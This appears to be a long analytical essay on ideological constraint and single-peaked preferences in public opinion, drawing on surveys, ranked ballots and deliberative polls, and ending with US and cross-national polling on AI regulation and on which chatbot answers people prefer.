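Researchers who think the public is more ideological than this point out that random error in individual answers makes every correlation between them look weaker than it is. Averaging many answers gives a much more reliable score because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, says this approach, which Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used in 2008, has led to more optimistic conclusions about the public. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, likewise argue that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion.

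Averaging a person's answers across issues increases the share of variance due to ideology. Suppose that, as in the 2014 estimates, the variance in each answer is 14% ideology, 42% issue-specific opinion and 44% instability (rounded to add up to 100). If a researcher averages answers on k issues, ideology's contribution stays at 14 because it pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction. The other two parts vary independently from issue to issue, so their combined contribution falls from 86 to 86/k. Ideology's share of the variance in the average is then 14/(14 + 86/k).

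| Issues averaged | Share of the score due to ideology | Correlation between two interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 89% | 0.94 |

Averaging each person's answers over 20 issues makes the public look stable and ideological, even though nobody's opinions have changed. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes people's real opinions on immigration and marijuana, because these cancel out in the same way. The average measures someone's general leaning well, but ideology still accounts for only 14% of the variation in any one answer.

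A researcher would have to average several questions about the same issue to remove the noise and keep the opinions. Even with unlimited questions, ideology's share would rise only to 14/(14 + 42), or 25%. So measurement error can make people with real opinions look as if they have none, but it is a poor explanation for why a single line doesn't describe those opinions.

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, tested the measurement-error argument more directly with the same survey. If people's answers were just ideology plus noise, two answers on the same issue in different rounds should agree about as weakly as two answers on different issues. In fact the average correlation was 0.56 within issues and only 0.13 between them. (The division into three parts implies almost exactly this: 14% plus 42% is 56%, and ideology alone is 14%.)

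### Two people with the same score

Broockman's larger complaint is that these scores misdescribe the people in the middle. In the 2014 survey, 1 and 2 stood for policies to the left of nearly all Democrats in Congress, 3 for the typical Democratic position, 4 for something between the parties, 5 for the typical Republican position, and 6 and 7 for policies to the right of most Republicans. Consider three people who answer on two issues:

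| | Health care | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Farid | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Grace | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Elena and Farid disagree as much as the scale allows on both issues, but they get the same left-right score, 4. Grace, who is a moderate, also scores 4, so the score doesn't distinguish her from them. If a politician sees three voters at 4 and adopts the middle policy on both issues, only Grace gets what she wants.

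There seem to be many people like Elena and Farid. On the typical issue, about 45% of the public chose one of the four most extreme options and only 18% chose the middle one. Broockman also gave people scores based on 21 yes-or-no questions, and those with middling scores were no more likely than those at the ends to support moderate policies. On this evidence, left-right scores mainly measure how consistently someone takes the same side.

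People with these mixed opinions may still have single-peaked preferences on each issue. Elena may like a health care policy less the further it is from 1, and an immigration policy less the further it is from 7. Respondents chose only their favorite policy on each issue, so we can't tell from the survey whether their preferences are single-peaked.

### How many people fit one dimension

In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to separate people like Grace from people like Elena and Farid. They used surveys from 2010 to 2018, which had 285,485 respondents in total and at least 20 policy questions each, and looked for patterns in yes-or-no answers. Suppose three questions are ordered so that anyone who fits the left-right line and answers one conservatively must also answer every later one conservatively. With L for liberal and C for conservative, four patterns fit the line: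 LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC. The other four, such as CLC, do not.

Someone tossing a coin would fit the line half the time with three questions. With 20, only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns fit perfectly, which is why the method needs long surveys. Real answers contain errors, so Fowler and colleagues calculated how probable each person's answers were under three descriptions:

- The person has a position on the left-right line, which sets the chance of each answer.
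- The person has real opinions that don't follow the line. Everyone in this group has the same chance of saying yes to a given question, whatever their other answers.
- The person is inattentive and says yes half the time.

They estimated that 72.8% of respondents belonged to the first group, 20.7% to the second and 6.5% to the third. They then defined moderates as the middle third of the first group, or about 24% of everyone. The 24% follows from this definition, since moderates would be a third of the first group even if the whole country had moved to the extremes.

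On questions that the model had not used, these moderates were less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions that fewer than 35% of people supported, which is better evidence that they are really moderate. This conflicts with Broockman's finding, and Fowler and colleagues suggest that inattentive people, whose random answers often look extreme, may explain the difference. But an unpopular answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't show how extreme a policy the person wants. Someone who opposes a $15 minimum wage may want a slightly smaller increase or no minimum wage at all.

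In a reply also called *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object mainly to the second group. Because its members all have the same chance of giving each answer, the group can represent only one kind of unusual opinion. If it describes people who are liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, people with the reverse combination don't fit in it. The model usually puts them near the middle of the left-right line, because a line can pass close to more people than a single point can.

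To see how much this mattered, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people answering 75 questions on 15 subjects. A third of these people had opinions on each subject that were unrelated to their opinions on the others, but the model still placed about three-quarters of them on the left-right line. In another test, they created artificial surveys with the same correlations between questions as the real ones, but in which a single process generated everyone's answers. The model placed about as many people on the line as it had in the real data.

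This second test seriously undermines the 72.8% figure. If the model finds distinct types of people where none exist, its percentages don't measure how common each type is. The estimates also varied widely between surveys, from 62% on the line in 2015 to 82% in 2017, which is surprising if they measure how people organize their opinions. Adding a second dimension put even more people in the first group. Fowler and colleagues took this as a sign of further structure, but Broockman and Lauderdale point out that a plane passes close to even more people than a line does.

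Part of the disagreement would remain even if the model sorted everyone correctly, because 72.8% is a share of people and 14% is a share of variation. A line can describe someone better than two poor alternatives do and still predict most of that person's opinions badly. Anyone inferring a person's view on a particular issue needs to know the share of variation. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend counting true moderates by asking about many issues, offering explicitly moderate options and repeating the questions. A person who keeps choosing the middle policy is a moderate on that issue, and researchers don't need to infer this from a score.

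### Parties and the growth of structure

Public opinion has become more one-dimensional since Converse wrote. Hare examined national election surveys from 1980 to 2016 with a model that let each issue's connection to the left-right line change over time. Opinions on social and cultural issues increasingly lined up with opinions on economic ones, much as civil rights had earlier merged into the main dimension in Congress. Hare found this trend at every level of political sophistication, with the less sophisticated catching up. But the 2014 survey comes from near the end of this period, so public opinion can be much more one-dimensional than it was and still be far less so than that of legislators.

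Hare links the change to party leaders, who took more consistent positions and so gave voters clearer signals about which opinions go together. Converse had proposed a similar mechanism, in which a small number of people assemble ideas into packages and others learn the packages without necessarily learning the reasons behind them. On this account, someone may know that opponents of gun control also tend to oppose higher taxes without being able to explain why.

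An experiment by Coppock and Green (2022) supports the idea that the connections between people's opinions are partly social. If a person's opinions depended on one another, changing one should change related ones. This did not happen even among elites, whose opinions were otherwise consistent. A further experiment suggested that elites may be consistent because they are more likely to face criticism for inconsistent positions. If much of the structure in people's opinions comes from parties and social pressure, we should expect less of it on new issues, at least until the parties take sides.

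## Ranked ballots and deliberative polls

Ranked ballots, unlike roll calls, allow a direct test of single-peakedness. When Conitzer published an article on single-peaked preferences in 2009, Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often voters' rankings are single-peaked, and expected the answer to vary greatly between elections. Several researchers have since measured this. They found that the rankings of large groups are almost never exactly single-peaked, and that most groups whose rankings are single-peaked hardly disagree about anything.

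### Sports tables, music charts and other rankings

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled 7,582 sets of rankings. They call each set an election, although most contain no voters in the usual sense. In one dataset, the candidates are Formula 1 drivers, and each lap of a race is a ballot that ranks them by speed. In others, the ballots are weekly rankings of tennis players, daily Spotify charts, or lists of universities ordered by different criteria. To compare the datasets, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 samples of 15 options and 30 ballots from each of twelve datasets.

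Only 79 of the 6,000 samples (1.3%) were single-peaked. This is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ranking of 15 options fits a given axis about once in 80 million tries. But 77 of the 79 came from one dataset, the weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, which change little from week to week. In 78 of the 79, every ballot had the same favorite. In 86% of them, the average ballot differed from a consensus ranking on fewer than two of the 105 pairs of options. The 77 are also not independent, because all 500 samples of fighters came from 31 sets of rankings.

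Groups like these are weak evidence for a shared axis because so many axes fit their rankings. If 30 people rank 15 options identically, 16,384 axes fit, half of them mirror images of the other half. If one more person ranks the options in exactly the opposite order, only one axis and its mirror image still fit.

Boehmer and Schaar ran into this problem. Their program placed almost everyone's favorite toward one end of the axis, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of extreme tastes. When they changed how the program broke ties, the favorites moved to the middle.

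Most of the other samples were far from single-peaked. In a typical one, Boehmer and Schaar had to remove about 23 of the 30 ballots before the rest fitted a single axis. When they removed options instead, they had to remove at least 11 of the 15 in 44% of the samples. Any set of ballots is single-peaked after 13 removals, because only two options remain. In samples where they had to remove 23 or more ballots, the remaining ballots seem to have been largely copies of each other.

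The results also depend on whose rankings go into a group. When the ballots were one country's Spotify charts on different days of a month, removing five or fewer songs made half of the samples single-peaked. Every sample of different countries' charts from the same day required removing at least nine songs.

### Political ballots

Votes for politicians are even further from single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar cite a 2013 study by Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier of two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters. In both sets, the researchers had to remove over 95% of the voters to make the rest single-peaked. Only about 0.07% of random ballots would fit any given axis, so even a few percent fitting could reflect some structure, but it would not provide the guarantees that single-peakedness brings.

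Sui and colleagues also asked how many axes they would need if each voter could be matched to whichever axis fit their ballot. One set of ballots required more than 36 axes and the other more than 263. Allowing two dimensions considerably reduced the number of deletions, which suggests that the ballots had some order, but majority cycles can still occur in two dimensions.

Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of single-peakedness in five-candidate elections for the presidency of the American Psychological Association. Mattei used film ratings from a Netflix competition to build elections with three or four options, and 0.03% of those elections were single-peaked.

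### How often cycles occur

Majority cycles are much rarer than violations of single-peakedness. Popov and colleagues, who also studied the psychologists' elections, found one dataset in which no option beat every other option in 6.7% of elections. In their other datasets, this happened in less than 0.3% of elections.

Of Boehmer and Schaar's samples, 86% had an option that beat every other. Another 8% had one that never lost but tied at least once, which can happen because the number of ballots is even. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option. Each of these samples must contain a cycle, because repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an option already visited. Cycles probably occur in more than 6% of samples, since the losing options can still beat each other in a circle when there is an overall winner.

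Cycles were most common when ballots tended to rank the options in opposite orders. One dataset ranks cities by indicators of quality of life, including pollution and access to health care. Big cities tend to do well on health care and badly on pollution. In about 35% of these samples, every city lost to at least one other.

### Before and after discussion

The best evidence about ordinary citizens comes from deliberative polls. The organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question panels of experts and policymakers. At the end, the organizers ask the original questions again.

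*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests whether discussion moves people toward single-peakedness, using nine of these polls, which covered thirteen issues. For each issue, it reports the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single axis. The deletion distance is the number of participants whose rankings don't fit that axis.

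| Issue | Options | Lowest possible share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (one poll) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (average of two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
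| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

(The British figures fall below the minimum because the minimum assumes strict rankings, and some participants were indifferent between options.)

The average increase over the thirteen issues was 10 percentage points. The largest increase was on revenue sharing in New Haven, where the options have an obvious order: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and compulsory sharing.

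Scores changed little on the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy. List and colleagues expected this because people had already been discussing these prominent issues at home. However, these were also the only issues with three options, so their scores had a higher minimum and less room to rise. List and colleagues found the same pattern after rescaling the scores to allow for the different minimums, but none of the prominent issues had four options, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

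An experiment in New Haven suggests that the weekend caused most of the change. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both halves, the increase on revenue sharing came mostly or entirely around the time they discussed it. If the briefing materials had caused the increase, it should have appeared before participants arrived.

On all thirteen issues in the polls, at least one option lost to no other, both before and after discussion. This was true even when few people fitted an axis. On the goals for electricity supply, only about a quarter of the participants in two of the polls fitted the best axis before discussion, but one goal was still undefeated.

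### Who changed most

For ten of the thirteen issues, List and colleagues could divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end of the weekend. The share who fitted the best axis rose by about 15 points among the better informed and 5 points among the rest.

This division also explains why the share changed so little overall on the three prominent issues. It rose by an average of 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 points among the others. On the Australian head of state, it rose from 79% to 88% in the better-informed group and fell from 86% to 68% in the less-informed group. The best axis had changed over the weekend, and some of the less-informed participants apparently still had rankings that fit the old one.

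### A shared axis or simple agreement

List and colleagues favor the explanation that discussion gives people a shared sense of what they disagree about, which the researchers call meta-agreement. For example, people discussing energy may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between on both. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean energy while still ordering the options the same way, from cheapest to cleanest.

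The increase in single-peakedness does not seem to come from people simply agreeing more, although a group that agrees completely is single-peaked. List and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favorite. After discussion, it rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, 69% of those with a first choice favored new wind or solar plants before the discussion. Afterward, 51% favored conservation and 29% favored wind or solar. First choices were more spread out, yet the share of people who fitted the best axis rose.

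But this check covers only first choices, and people can also agree about which options are bad. On all eight issues with four options, the two options with the fewest first choices after discussion were at the ends of the best axis. Anyone who ranks both of these below the other two fits that axis, however they order each pair. Participants could therefore have become more single-peaked just because more of them ranked the same two options last.

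The Texas results give some reason to suspect this. Three of the polls offered the same four electricity policies, and after discussion the best axis was different in each. In two, new fossil fuel plants were at one end and buying electricity from elsewhere was at the other, with renewables and conservation in between. That order is hard to interpret as the scale from environmental to economic benefits that List and colleagues suggest. Revenue sharing is a much better case for meta-agreement, because the best axis was the natural one both before and after discussion.

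Some of the measured increase may also come from more people completing their rankings. In the Texas poll just described, 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice beforehand, compared with 224 afterward. The others presumably tied their top options or skipped the question, but List and colleagues still include them in the total when calculating the share who fit. If nobody without a first choice fitted the axis, the share among everyone else fell from 94 of 149 (63%) to 129 of 224 (58%). Making the same adjustment on all thirteen issues cuts the average increase from 10 percentage points to about 5. Most of the increase on revenue sharing remains, with the share rising from 57% to 82%.

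Participants may also have copied the rankings of politicians they liked. If politicians' rankings are close to single-peaked, their followers' rankings will be too, even if no one thought much about them. The larger increase among better-informed participants counts against this being the full explanation, although well-informed people may also be better at picking up which opinions go together. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy use computer simulations to argue that the usual account, in which discussion prevents cycles by creating a shared axis, needs qualification.

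### Wanting the government to do something

List and colleagues derived the axis from the data. Egan (2014), in *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, instead measured Americans' preferences on the standard left-right axis, using national surveys designed for the purpose. Many of these preferences were double-peaked. When people think current policy on a problem is working badly, and there are credible alternatives to both its left and right, many prefer either alternative to the moderate status quo. They want the government to "do something", even if that means adopting a policy from the other side.

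Double-peaked preferences were less common on issues where people disagree about the goal itself. Two people who both want less crime might each prefer the other's remedy to doing nothing, but people who disagree about whether abortion should be legal have no such reason to accept each other's policies. Egan also found that double-peaked preferences become more common when outside events make the public more worried about a problem.

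Preferences like these can make the median a bad choice. Suppose 40 people favor a liberal policy, 35 favor a conservative one and 25 favor the status quo. On the left-right axis, the status quo is the median favorite. But if everyone in the first two groups ranks it last, the status quo loses to either alternative 75 to 25. A voting method that collects only people's favorites and picks the median would still choose it.

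Double-peaked preferences on the left-right axis show that this axis is wrong for the group, but a different axis may fit the same people. If the 25 supporters of the status quo all rank the liberal policy second, nobody ranks it last, so the group is single-peaked on an axis with the liberal policy in the middle. That policy is then the median favorite and beats both of the others. If some of the 25 rank the conservative policy second instead, every option is somebody's last choice, and no axis works.

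### Exact and approximate single-peakedness

A group is not exactly single-peaked if even one voter doesn't fit the axis, so larger groups are less likely to pass the exact test. If each voter independently had a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be 37% for 100 voters and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 voters. We can therefore infer little about the typical voter from a low rate of exactly single-peaked elections. The Irish result is stronger evidence against single-peakedness because it measures the share of voters who fit, which was under 5%.

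Approximate single-peakedness is a more realistic standard, but it does not rule out majority cycles. Suppose fifty people share Ana's ranking of the chatbot policies (Answer, Warn, Refer), fifty share Ben's (Warn, Refer, Answer) and one shares Chloe's (Refer, Answer, Warn). All but one of the 101 rankings are single-peaked on the axis Answer, Warn, Refer. Yet majorities prefer Answer to Warn (51 to 50), Warn to Refer (100 to 1) and Refer to Answer (51 to 50).

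Cycles like this require very close votes. If five people switch from Ana's ranking to Ben's, Warn beats Answer by 55 to 46 and the cycle disappears. List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings of three options and found that an undefeated option was more likely when more of the voters fitted one axis. An option is certain to beat every rival if, among the voters who fit the axis, it beats each one by more votes than there are voters who don't fit.

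## American opinion on AI risk and regulation

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI, but they differ in whom they trust to regulate it. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. But in a Pew survey that March, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. In contrast, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans.

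### Where the parties agree and divide

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar contrast within one Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted in May 2026. Large majorities of both parties said AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the country to coordinate with others, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

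Pollsters have asked about regulation in several ways. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 registered voters whether they wanted significant, some or minimal regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more or less regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount.

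Two other polls, both by YouGov, covered the speed of AI's progress (YouGov, 2026) and the risks of AI (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, covered AI safety and Donald Trump's handling of AI policy.

| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
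| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May-June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Significant regulation | Verasight, April 2026 | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| More regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
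| Coordinate with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June-July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The gap between the parties tends to be small when the question is about AI and larger when it is about a government. People asked whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, for example, may also be judging the Trump administration. The exception is the question about very serious risks, which split the parties by 24 points even though it didn't mention a government. That may be because it measures strength of feeling, and many Republicans might call the risks serious but not very serious.

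In another Annenberg survey, from February and March 2026, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes AI as relatively unpolarized because this was the smallest gap of the eight policy areas tested. A 65-point gap is still large, though, and it probably reflects opinions of Harris and Trump far more than opinions of AI.

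Agreement can also depend on leaving out the downsides. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which hardly anyone has a reason to oppose. In a Politico poll summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind as a result. Mentioning China doesn't always divide people this way. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The Politico question explicitly presented falling behind as a possible consequence of caution, which may explain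 the difference.

### Whether the parties are sorting

Sorting means that members of the two parties move toward opposite sides of an issue. Detecting it requires asking the same question at different times, because the gaps in the table above vary so much with the wording. Pew and Annenberg have both repeated questions. Pew Research Center's 2026 figures come from *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults.

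| Position | Dates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% |
| Government has done too little | early to mid-2026 | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% |
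| Oppose new data centers in their area | early to mid-2026 | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% |
| Expect AI to have a negative impact on the US | early to mid-2026 | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% |

The change in confidence in the government is weak evidence of sorting. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and each party had less confidence when the other held the White House. The gap between the parties fell from 16 points to 13.

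Confidence in companies is better evidence. Republicans and Democrats were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026. Views of OpenAI also diverged. In an Axios Harris poll, its reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). But Anthropic, which had recently clashed with the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point, so people may be reacting to each company's politics as well as to AI.

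In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This fits the fall in Republican concern after 2023, although people are often poor judges of how their own opinions have changed. The parties' concern converged between 2023 and 2025 because Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried. If both trends have continued, Democrats are now more worried than Republicans.

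There is no sign of partisan sorting within 2026 in Annenberg's data. All three partisan gaps narrowed by two or three points, but with about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans in each round, each gap is uncertain by roughly 7 points in either direction. Opposition to local data centers changed most clearly, rising by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months without widening the partisan gap.

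Voters also haven't settled on which party is better on AI. In September 2026, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) put Democrats ahead on the issue by 42% to 29%, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small edge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% of voters had no opinion about which party would handle AI better, compared with 4-6% on each of the other six issues. Many people therefore don't yet have a party position to follow.

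### Gender, education, age and use of AI

Other traits often predict how people feel about AI better than party does. When Verasight asked people whether AI would improve their daily life, 53% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats said it would, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 12 points between men and women (57% and 45%) and 15 points between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education (59% and 44%).

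Women are more negative about AI than men on most questions. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that only 17% of women expected it to affect them positively, compared with 29% of men. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots at all, so exposure alone does not explain the difference.

Education has a less consistent effect. Graduates were more hopeful about their daily lives. But they were also more concerned about AI's environmental impact than people who had not finished high school (45% compared with 25%), according to a University of Chicago poll reported in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Navigator Research found that 51% of college-educated women were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 45% of all women.

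The evidence on age is contradictory. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that adults under 30 were the most opposed to local data centers (70% against), but in the YouGov poll taken a few weeks earlier they were the least opposed (50% against). Fox News found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace for AI. Five months later, it found the younger group much less likely to put protecting the public before innovation (66% compared with 88%). Pollsters usually interview only a few hundred people under 30, but small samples alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

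Young adults' concerns about AI have also changed quickly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. The age gap found in any one poll could therefore soon be out of date.

People who use AI often are much less anxious about it, but they are nearly as likely as the public overall to want more regulation. In the Navigator Research poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used AI. Among frequent users, 62% wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of the whole public.

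### What percentages can and cannot show

The small gaps between the parties show only that party is not the axis along which opinion about AI divides. Opinion might divide along a different axis, several axes, or none. Which of these is true depends on constraint, meaning how well people's answers to some questions predict their answers to others.

Imagine two countries, each with two parties. In both countries, 60% of each party think AI is moving too fast, and 60% of each party want more regulation. In the first country, the answers of every 100 members of either party look like this:

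| | Want more regulation | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI is moving too fast | 60 | 0 |
| Do not | 0 | 40 |

In the second country, they look like this:

| | Want more regulation | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI is moving too fast | 36 | 24 |
| Do not | 24 | 16 |

Poll results broken down by party would be the same in both countries. But in the first, the correlation between the answers is 1, so a single scale from relaxed to worried describes everyone perfectly. In the second, the correlation is 0, so knowing someone's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the other. If further questions followed the same patterns, one dimension would be enough for the first country, while the second would need a separate dimension for every question.

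Large party gaps don't imply that opinions are strongly correlated either. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think the government had done too little, and 24 points more likely to call AI's risks very serious. If the parties are equal in size and party is the only thing connecting the two answers, their covariance is the product of half of each gap, 0.11 × 0.12, or about 0.013. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two answers (0.46 and 0.49) gives a correlation of about 0.06. Any stronger correlation would have to come from a connection between the two answers within each party, which can't be calculated from party percentages.

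Percentages are more informative when we compare several groups on several questions. These are from Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, which counts people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month:

| | Expect a negative impact on the US | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 54% | 71% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 63% |
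| Difference | 25 | 8 |
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| Difference | 5 | 22 |

AI users and non-users differ mostly in what they expect from AI, while the parties differ mostly on regulation. If the answers to both questions depended only on how worried people are about AI, the question that divides users from non-users more sharply should also divide the parties more sharply. The contrast is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error, so at least two things must be influencing the answers. The second may be people's opinion of the Trump administration rather than an opinion about AI.

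The Annenberg Public Policy Center also published one direct comparison between answers to different questions. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The two opinions are therefore related, but not closely. From these figures, expectations account for at least 5-6% of the variation in answers about regulation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. Party accounts for about the same share. The average correlation between different issues in Broockman's 2014 survey was lower, at 0.13, but those issues were as far apart as immigration and health care. One might expect two questions about AI to be more closely related than this.

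Low constraint does not mean that people answer at random. Annenberg surveyed 1,241 of its early 2026 respondents again in the summer. Their answers in the two rounds correlated at 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on local data centers. The corresponding average in Broockman's survey was 0.56, over a shorter interval. On these two questions at least, Americans' opinions about AI seem about as stable as their opinions on older issues.

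The usual next step is a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions that reproduce the correlations between many answers. None of these polls came with one, so they don't estimate how many factors organize American opinion about AI or how much of the variance those factors explain. Annenberg's data could support an attempt, because across its two rounds it asked about AI's expected impact in 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety online. But people often give similar answers throughout a long list of similar questions, which would make one dimension look stronger than it is. A convincing analysis would need to mix different kinds of questions, such as those on risks, regulation, international cooperation and how AI systems should behave.

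A European Commission survey found that fears of losing work to AI were highest among younger, poorer and less-educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). In Verasight's poll, Americans with less education were likewise more likely to agree strongly that AI would increase unemployment. Neither finding shows how worry about jobs relates to people's other opinions about AI.

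### Regulating AI and choosing its answers

Even complete data on people's views of AI regulation might be little help in predicting how they want a chatbot to behave. Regulation questions are mostly about who should set the rules and how strict the rules should be for companies, while the ibuprofen dispute is about what the chatbot should tell the user. Someone might want to make companies legally liable for dangerous medical errors and still want the chatbot to give a full answer, and someone who opposes any new law might hope that companies choose to send such users to a doctor. Nearly everyone wants to keep AI under human control, but Answer, Warn and Refer are all compatible with that.

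Of these polls, the one most closely related to AI behavior is about health care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 which tasks AI should perform, and whether it should do so alone or with human review. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. For diagnoses and treatments, 60% were uncomfortable with using AI and 30% were comfortable. Opinion varied considerably by task, which a question about AI in general would miss.

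These questions still concern what job AI should have, not what it should say when someone asks for advice. Many Americans also have little experience with chatbots to draw on. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 51% of adults did not use them, and only 20% had used one for medical advice.

The health care questions have a natural axis, from no AI, through AI with human review, to AI alone. Most people's preferences may well be single-peaked on it. But a patient who needs a translator might have a double-peaked preference, ranking both a human interpreter and an instant AI translation above an AI translation that has to wait for a human to check it.

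## A five-country survey of preferred chatbot answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between possible answers to everyday prompts. The study is good evidence that AI models give similar answers to one another, but much weaker evidence that people have stable positions on the two value dimensions it measures.

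### Prompts and value dimensions

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, with samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60, such as requests for dinner ideas or advice on public speaking, and picked their preferred answer to each from four short ones. Two answers represented opposite poles of a value dimension, a third balanced the two, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers work.

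For 42 of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found by factor analysis of the World Values Survey. That survey asks people in many countries questions such as how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is justifiable.

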